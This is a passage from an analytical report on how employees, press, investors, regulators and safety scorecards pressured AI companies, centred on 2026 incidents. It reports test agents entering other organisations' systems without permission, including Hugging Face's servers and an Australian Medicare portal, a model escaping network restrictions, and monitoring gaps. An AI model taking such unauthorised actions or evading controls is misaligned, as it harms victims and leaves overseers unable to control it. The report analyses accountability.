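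Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. They also had little reason to side with the board, which had made a serious accusation and published no evidence for it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave details only the following May, when she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she had published examples that Friday, some employees might have hesitated, though they would still have had the same financial interest in the sale.

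Employees who can threaten to leave have power over an AI company, but they do not necessarily want it to be more cautious. If a journalist exposes the company, its staff may defend it.

### What made companies yield quickly

| Case | Trigger | Time to concession | What the employer gave up | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Press report | About three months | A small contract and future weapons work | The pledge ended in February 2025 |
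| OpenAI board, 2023 | Its own dismissal of Altman | Under five days | The dismissal and three board seats | Altman stayed |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Press report | Six days | A threat to former staff | No known reversal |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Its own announcement | Three days | Some freedom in how the military could use its models | OpenAI repeated its limits in July |

In all four cases, the people applying pressure had alternatives. ChatGPT's users could switch to Claude, and the employees could work for Microsoft or another developer. The companies also gave up little by conceding, although the directors who lost their seats in 2023 faced serious personal consequences.

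In the three fastest cases, the people applying pressure had their own privacy, shares or right to speak at stake. The Google employees were mostly acting for strangers. They took three months to win, and Google later dropped the pledge it had made to satisfy them. But Google did leave Maven, so harm to strangers can move a company when its employees feel responsible for it. The later protest over Nimbus also concerned strangers, but the contract was bigger and the job market worse, and Google fired the protesters.

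These comparisons rest on a few famous cases, and three of the four in the table involve OpenAI. As with boycotts, cases where pressure failed are easier to miss. The companies may also have responded quickly because they had little to do. Rewriting a contract takes days, and Google could keep working on Maven for months after announcing that it would leave.

### A letter about the pace of development

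In July 2026 employees took up a demand that would cost AI companies much more to meet. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerned the speed of AI development itself. AI companies endorsed it, but their endorsement is a statement of policy and will amount to a correction only if development slows.

The companies' next actions are hard to attribute to the letter. OpenAI's training pause that September followed incidents with its agents. In November, neither the debate over reserving the most advanced models for internal use nor OpenAI's release of its pretraining measurements required any company to build more slowly.

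A company risks little by endorsing a slower pace if it waits for its competitors to slow down first. Employees achieve little by acting alone, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic over the pace of development still works for a company in the same race. Leaving the industry would be a clearer protest, but a company can replace one researcher. Hundreds would have to leave together to put pressure on it, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. That threat protected the value of their shares, but a demand for slower development would probably reduce it.

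## Late disclosures, investors and regulators in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that at least four developers were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents had identifiable victims and dates, which critics of how a company trains its models can rarely point to, so we can measure how long the companies took to tell anyone.

| Case | Entry | Company knew | Public knew | Entry to publication | First to disclose | What followed |
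|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Not known | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic | Halted tests |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Not known | By late September | Under five months | Not known | Mention by a European commissioner |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | Australia's prime minister | Taskforce, parliamentary hearing, apology |
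| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | 10 days | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI | Training pause, outside review, subpoena |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | By 26 August | Not known | Meta | Possibly a delayed model |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Most come from government emails and messages released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day. Anthropic's dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The range of delays allows for any day in April.

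The evidence on Google is the weakest. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the regional Ukrainian news site bzh.life, repeats an earlier report without naming its source. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technology, also listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose agents had caused incidents, so Google's agents probably did cause some kind of incident.

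### A day in one case, six weeks in another

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

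An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public found out 56 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the problem in early July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

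The 97 days in the Medicare case divide into three parts. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of past runs, and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The Australian government accounted for the last 14. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Victims may also want to keep a breach quiet, so a duty to notify them would not necessarily inform the public.

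(The delay of 84 days that Tom's Hardware gave for notifying the agency seems to run from an American date to an Australian one. With both dates in Australian time it is 83.)

OpenAI went public one day after it understood its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it knew of the Medicare breach for about six weeks before the prime minister announced it. One plausible reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already published about the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay secret. Services Australia, by contrast, suspected nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and that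 waiting had been a mistake.

The two incidents also differed in seriousness, which could explain some of the gap. Agents had taken over production servers at Hugging Face. The Australian portal held aggregate health statistics, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

In mid-September OpenAI set itself a deadline of six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure, and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish the Medicare breach by 28 August, thirteen days before it told the agency. But the company decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, so it could still justify a long delay.

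Unusually, exposure in both cases depended on information from OpenAI itself. Hugging Face found the attack but needed OpenAI to identify the attacker, and the prime minister announced what OpenAI had told his government. The location of a secret missile silo usually reveals its owner, but an AI agent can enter a computer system from anywhere, and the victim may see only an unknown intruder.

Publicity about one incident seems to have helped prompt companies to disclose others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began the review that found the Medicare breach. Anthropic disclosed its three cases nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta came forward within weeks. This resembles the effect of the American workplace-safety press releases on neighbouring employers, except that the AI companies responded by disclosing past incidents. They may have searched their records because they feared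 exposure, or because they had just learned what to look for.

By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The well-known cases are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative share of the total.

### What the companies stopped doing

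Several pauses and promises followed, but the order of events often leaves it unclear whether publicity caused them.

| Change | Date | What came just before | Likelier trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down a service used for training | 20 July | It found that agents had compromised its own research systems | Its own finding |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August | The Hugging Face attack and early results from its Astra model | Cannot be separated |
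| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some training | By 31 August | Its disclosure of three breaches | Its own finding, perhaps prompted by OpenAI's case |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI, offer to embed outside evaluators | September | Two months of publicised incidents | Cannot be separated |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training for 11 days | 20 September to 1 October | A research model got past network restrictions | Its own finding |
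| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Poor results in its own safety tests | Its own finding, amid heavy publicity |

The July shutdown is the clearest case of a company responding to its own discovery. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the shutdown to the day before OpenAI's public admission. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but nobody had publicly connected it to OpenAI.

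The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In one statement, OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, and in another it also cited rapid progress in its internal research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. That evidence would have been a reason to pause even if no outsider had heard of the incident.

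The pause was also narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* specified that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, then restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's conduct earlier that summer is some evidence that public exposure mattered. In early July, agents overloaded one of its internal systems and caused an outage that nobody outside the company knew about. Staff repaired and rebuilt the system, and cyber evaluations resumed within days. After the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped some training for two weeks and ordered a much broader review. But the attack was much more serious than the outage, and by then the company's leaders understood what the agents had been doing, so they might have responded as strongly even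 if the attack had stayed private.

The September pause looks less like a response to publicity than it did at the time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said in October it had resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. By that count, the pause began on 20 September, the day a research model got past its restrictions and four days before the Australian prime minister spoke. OpenAI may be counting from when it stopped the affected run, and the wider pause may have come later that week. It was also discussing the Medicare breach with the Australian government by 19 September, so it could have expected bad news. Even so, the escape is enough to explain the pause.

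It is also hard to tell whether publicity influenced the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes that decision to poor results in safety evaluations, which OpenAI had without outside help. But OpenAI had just apologised for agents exceeding their instructions, so it had more to lose by releasing another model that might do the same. Publicity could therefore have raised the standard the model had to meet.

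Anthropic described its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. Less than two weeks later, Amodei committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Employees had called for a slower pace in *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so the offer may have been a response to them as well as to the incidents.

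An outside evaluator's findings depend on the terms of the review. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only for events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which OpenAI described in its own report. METR and Redwood found more to criticise in a separate pilot review. In October they reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

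In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past activity, according to Information Age. At the hearing, Kwon said the share of its computing power used to improve its models' alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". If accurate, that increase is a bigger change in conduct than an eleven-day pause, because it takes computing power away from other uses for as long as it lasts. Outsiders cannot confirm the share from satellite images.

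Meta also delayed a model. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but this does not show that Meta's own incident caused the delay.

### Investors kept buying

There is little sign that investors punished these companies in the autumn, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money.

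| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Basis for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion, last private round | About $1.5 trillion, November | Price of the share sale, counting staff options and restricted shares |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.5 billion, April–June | $17.0 billion, July–September | Company filing |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion, March | About $1.4 trillion, September | Bloomberg report of a planned funding round |
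| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion, 2025 | Near $70 billion, September | Axios report, unnamed sources |

OpenAI's figures are uncertain. In August the Business Times put its annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, so the September report implies a rise of up to three-quarters in under seven weeks, though the two reports may define revenue differently. The $1.4 trillion is a valuation OpenAI hoped for, and investors had not yet bought in at that price.

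Anthropic's figures are firmer. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The wider market fell more than 2% that day. The listing came less than four months after Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three organisations, and after a month in which new incidents emerged.

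However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, when the incidents became public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, with third-quarter revenue 47% above the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, a rise of more than 140%. But companies rarely keep more than doubling their sales every quarter, and in June Anthropic had also briefly withdrawn two models for reasons unrelated to the incidents. A loss of trust may have contributed to the slowdown, but we can't tell from these figures.

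The share sale also valued Anthropic below the $2 trillion that the press had discussed in early October, though again there are explanations other than the incidents. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had become worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and whether it would ever pay for itself. But Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised doubts about whether these companies could expand. On that view, a safety incident matters to shareholders mainly if it slows sales.

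The incidents may have done more harm to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In June, OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. A delay can make it harder to raise money, although a company that can raise tens of billions privately can afford to wait.

Researchers cannot yet measure the reputational loss as they did for fined companies, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the incidents became known. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, but its share price also depends on its rockets and satellites. Alphabet's and Meta's share prices likewise depend on their advertising businesses. Anthropic's listing should make the loss from the next incident easier to isolate.

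Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, each company has a reason to want its competitors to be careful. Anthropic's public IPO filing also cites the recent incidents as an example of how autonomous systems can cause harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's risk section is more than twice as long as SpaceX's, which ran to 38 pages.

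A long list of risks is weak evidence that a company expects to lose money from them. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers have reason to list many. Still, investors can learn from Anthropic's warnings what might happen, and those who bought at $83 could read them before buying.

New shareholders will also have little say, or what Hirschman calls voice, in how Anthropic responds. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Public shareholders can sell their shares, which Hirschman calls exit, but most earlier investors cannot sell all of theirs for up to six months. The company also does not need investors to buy more shares soon. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then received about $79.4 billion from the offering, while its purchases and leases due within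 a year total $69.8 billion.

This independence could let Anthropic be more careful, but it could just as easily let the company ignore criticism. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and not to give in to business or political pressure, a promise that will be tested when a delay costs the company sales.

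Large customers may have more leverage than shareholders. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. The company would notice one of them leaving after an incident far more quickly than it would notice thousands of individuals cancelling their subscriptions.

### Inquiries and penalties

The most forceful government action against an AI model in 2026 came before the public knew of any of these incidents. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The episode shows that a regulator with the right powers can take a leading model off the market.

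Governments mostly responded to the incidents by asking questions. An inquiry can force a company to spend money on lawyers and hand over documents, but a sanction requires it to pay a penalty or change what it does. By the end of November, none of the inquiries described below had led to a reported fine or an order to stop training.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites an earlier New York Post report that the investigation had been under way for months, so it may have begun before the Hugging Face attack. In October the agency sent subpoenas covering security incidents and safeguards, but also marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's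 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC's interest in marketing may reflect the limits of its authority. It pursues unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was harmed as a chatbot customer. The agency would find it easier to act against a company that had promised its customers careful testing. As of 1 October, it had not said whether it had found any violation, Keith reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

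Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Senators can embarrass a company's leaders and propose laws, but they cannot fine it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack in August. State officials went further in October, when eight attorneys general sued the company under consumer-protection laws, which could lead to a penalty.

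Australia set up a taskforce that will consider whether OpenAI committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome a reporting rule. It has reason to prefer a rule that also binds its competitors, and the rule would add little burden if OpenAI already intends to report within twelve business days.

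The European Commission can impose larger penalties. On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes them as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

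Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents to the Commission as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She admitted that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Press coverage therefore helped a regulator that already had a legal right to the information. Journalists, who cannot make a company answer their questions, also depend on regulators.

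Companies with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $140 million based on its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $1 billion based on the first nine months of 2026. Both amounts are small compared with the $81.3 billion it raised in November. An order to restrict a model in Europe could hurt Anthropic more than the fine.

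Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and several of the agents ran on models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the Act would apply once a model escaped its test and affected the European market. If the courts reject that reading, the Act would give Europe no power over a model until its developer released it, even if the model had already broken into a European company.

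On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, which he called an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Outsiders could publicly criticise a company for breaking it, but only if the auditor or someone inside the company told them.

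## What repeated public scoring did to AI companies

Outsiders may never learn whether AI companies keep the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. But several research groups have scored the companies on earlier promises and on how much they publish. Two of these groups score the same companies repeatedly, so their scores can show whether a company that did badly one year did better the next. However, every leading developer gets a score, so unlike with the Chinese factories, there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

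### Transparency rose, then fell

Academic researchers have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which they rate developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used to train its main model. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average score |
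|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public material that the researchers found | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports that the companies wrote | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from seven companies, a search for the other six | 41 |

In 2024 the researchers asked each company for a report, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes much of that year's 21-point rise to these disclosures. They are the clearest sign in any of the scorecards that scoring can get companies to disclose more. The companies gave up little by disclosing some of the information, such as that they had used no human labour to create training data, but several also revealed for the first time how much compute they had used.

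The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford University (2025) cautioned that this was the first edition to change the indicators. Four companies were also new, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score at 14. But many companies scored in earlier editions also lost points. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

Part of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, and it still finished in the top three. Anthropic and Mistral sent the researchers a report in 2024 but not in 2025. A company can therefore withdraw from this kind of exposure by not responding, and it loses only points.

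Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two other companies no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the index works like a minimum standard that depends on how much rivals disclose, because a company that discloses less keeps its rank as long as its rivals do the same.

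The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95 points, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may demand more information than consumers do. These companies also compete less directly to build the most powerful models, so they may have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

### Four editions of safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has graded companies on safety since December 2024. Its staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says the grades are meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

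| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
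| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the three later editions. The number of indicators in the first edition comes from the Tom's Guide article *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

Six companies appear in all four editions. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The largest rise came when the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so that change may explain some of it. The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

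Even between those editions, a change of a few hundredths means nothing. Two experts left the panel and one joined, and each could choose how to weigh the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which probably reflects the grading at least as much as the company.

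The best evidence that companies responded concerns whistleblowing. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after reporters revealed the restrictions it placed on former staff. The institute told most of the other companies to publish theirs. By the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon. But California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers that September, which gave both companies another reason to work on their policies.

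Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, which is one of the indicators. Meta skipped the survey in December 2025 but answered in 2026, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and it fell from fourth to seventh. The experts also had more important reasons, since Meta had published a fuller safety framework and they found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

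Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the number of companies taking part. He has an interest in believing this, and participation had stopped growing. In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented replies from five companies as a win for transparency. Five companies replied again in July, when the institute graded nine companies instead of eight.

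A company that dislikes its grade can also dispute the grading. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. Axios pointed out that several of the experts are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Neither objection explains why a company's grade would change between editions, but a company can use both to defend an F to customers.

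Scoring also depends on someone continuing to do it, since a company that expects its critics to give up has less reason to change. Zach Stein-Perlman ran a separate scorecard called AI Lab Watch, which rated developers on their efforts to avert catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in 2026, but dated the list's latest update to September 2025 and had to add newer work itself.

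### Promises compared with the record

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

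The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. This commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave points only for what companies themselves had published, so a company could score zero here even if it protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its defences secret, and some of the sixteen mostly don't build models. The low score therefore shows that the public can't check whether the companies kept this promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them.

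OpenAI's 83% also looks odd beside the 1.32, or D+, that the Future of Life Institute gave it in December 2024, even though the evidence covered much the same period. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published some evidence for each of its promises, while the institute's experts judged whether its precautions were good enough. A company that had promised little could score well with Wang and colleagues and badly with the institute, and it can choose which score to advertise.

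*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published. In these documents, companies promise how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The paper used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

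A low score might just mean that the standard was unrealistic, especially since the assessors work for SaferAI, which helped to develop it. To address this, they took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. Each practice was evidently possible for at least one company, though a company that adopted them all would take on burdens that each of its competitors had partly avoided.

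Many of the promises are too vague for anyone to expose a breach. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often don't say who decides. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

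They wrote a suggestion for improvement for every company and criterion, 780 in all. That would be enough for an experiment, which is otherwise difficult with so few leading developers. A scorer could publicise a random half of the suggestions, send the other half privately, and check a year later which ones the companies had adopted. Each company's responses would depend on one another, so the result would be less certain than with 780 independent cases, but it would still be better evidence than a rise in the average grade.

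### High marks before an attack

All of these scores mainly measure what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough to judge.

OpenAI's case shows how much public scoring can miss. OpenAI led in risk assessment in the July 2026 edition because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with various outside testers. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when OpenAI's agents had already been reaching the internet without permission for about a week. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, four days after Axios reported the grades.

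The experts could not have known about the agents, and they did tell OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely inside the company. Their grade may also have been fair, since a company can test more thoroughly than its competitors and still miss something serious. But a customer who took the grade as evidence of what was happening inside OpenAI that month would have been badly misled.

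### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The companies these groups have scored most often have also backed away from some of their most important promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The clearest case is Anthropic, which promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

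Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping unilaterally would help nobody. The company also said that model testing had not produced clear enough thresholds and that governments had not acted as it had hoped.

The argument about competitors has merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The institute also criticises the companies' later calls for a coordinated slowdown, which would begin only if developers in several countries stopped together on terms that all could verify.

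The institute's experts accused the industry of "moving goalposts", and their first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, thought the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

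Yet the grades hardly changed. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Anyone at Anthropic who looked only at the grades would have concluded that dropping the pledge had not hurt the company. The experts liked the framework's detail and its commitments to outside audits, which may have outweighed the loss of the pledge.

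Customers don't seem to have punished it either. The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and Claude topped the App Store by the end of that week. Most new users had probably heard about the dispute with the Pentagon rather than the policy, so their choice is poor evidence of what customers thought of the policy.

Anthropic published the new policy openly, and experts criticised the company by name. In the decision model, the value of continuing had grown too large for this exposure to outweigh, because a pause in 2026 would have cost far more in lost sales than one in 2023. Low grades were followed by changes that cost almost nothing by comparison, such as sharing a whistleblowing policy.

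### When a promise becomes enforceable

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only criticism. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Someone who exposes a violation can send the evidence to the state's attorney general, who can sue even if customers don't react.

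The fine itself is tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, because a company that sells to banks and hospitals probably doesn't want a court to find that it broke its own safety rules.

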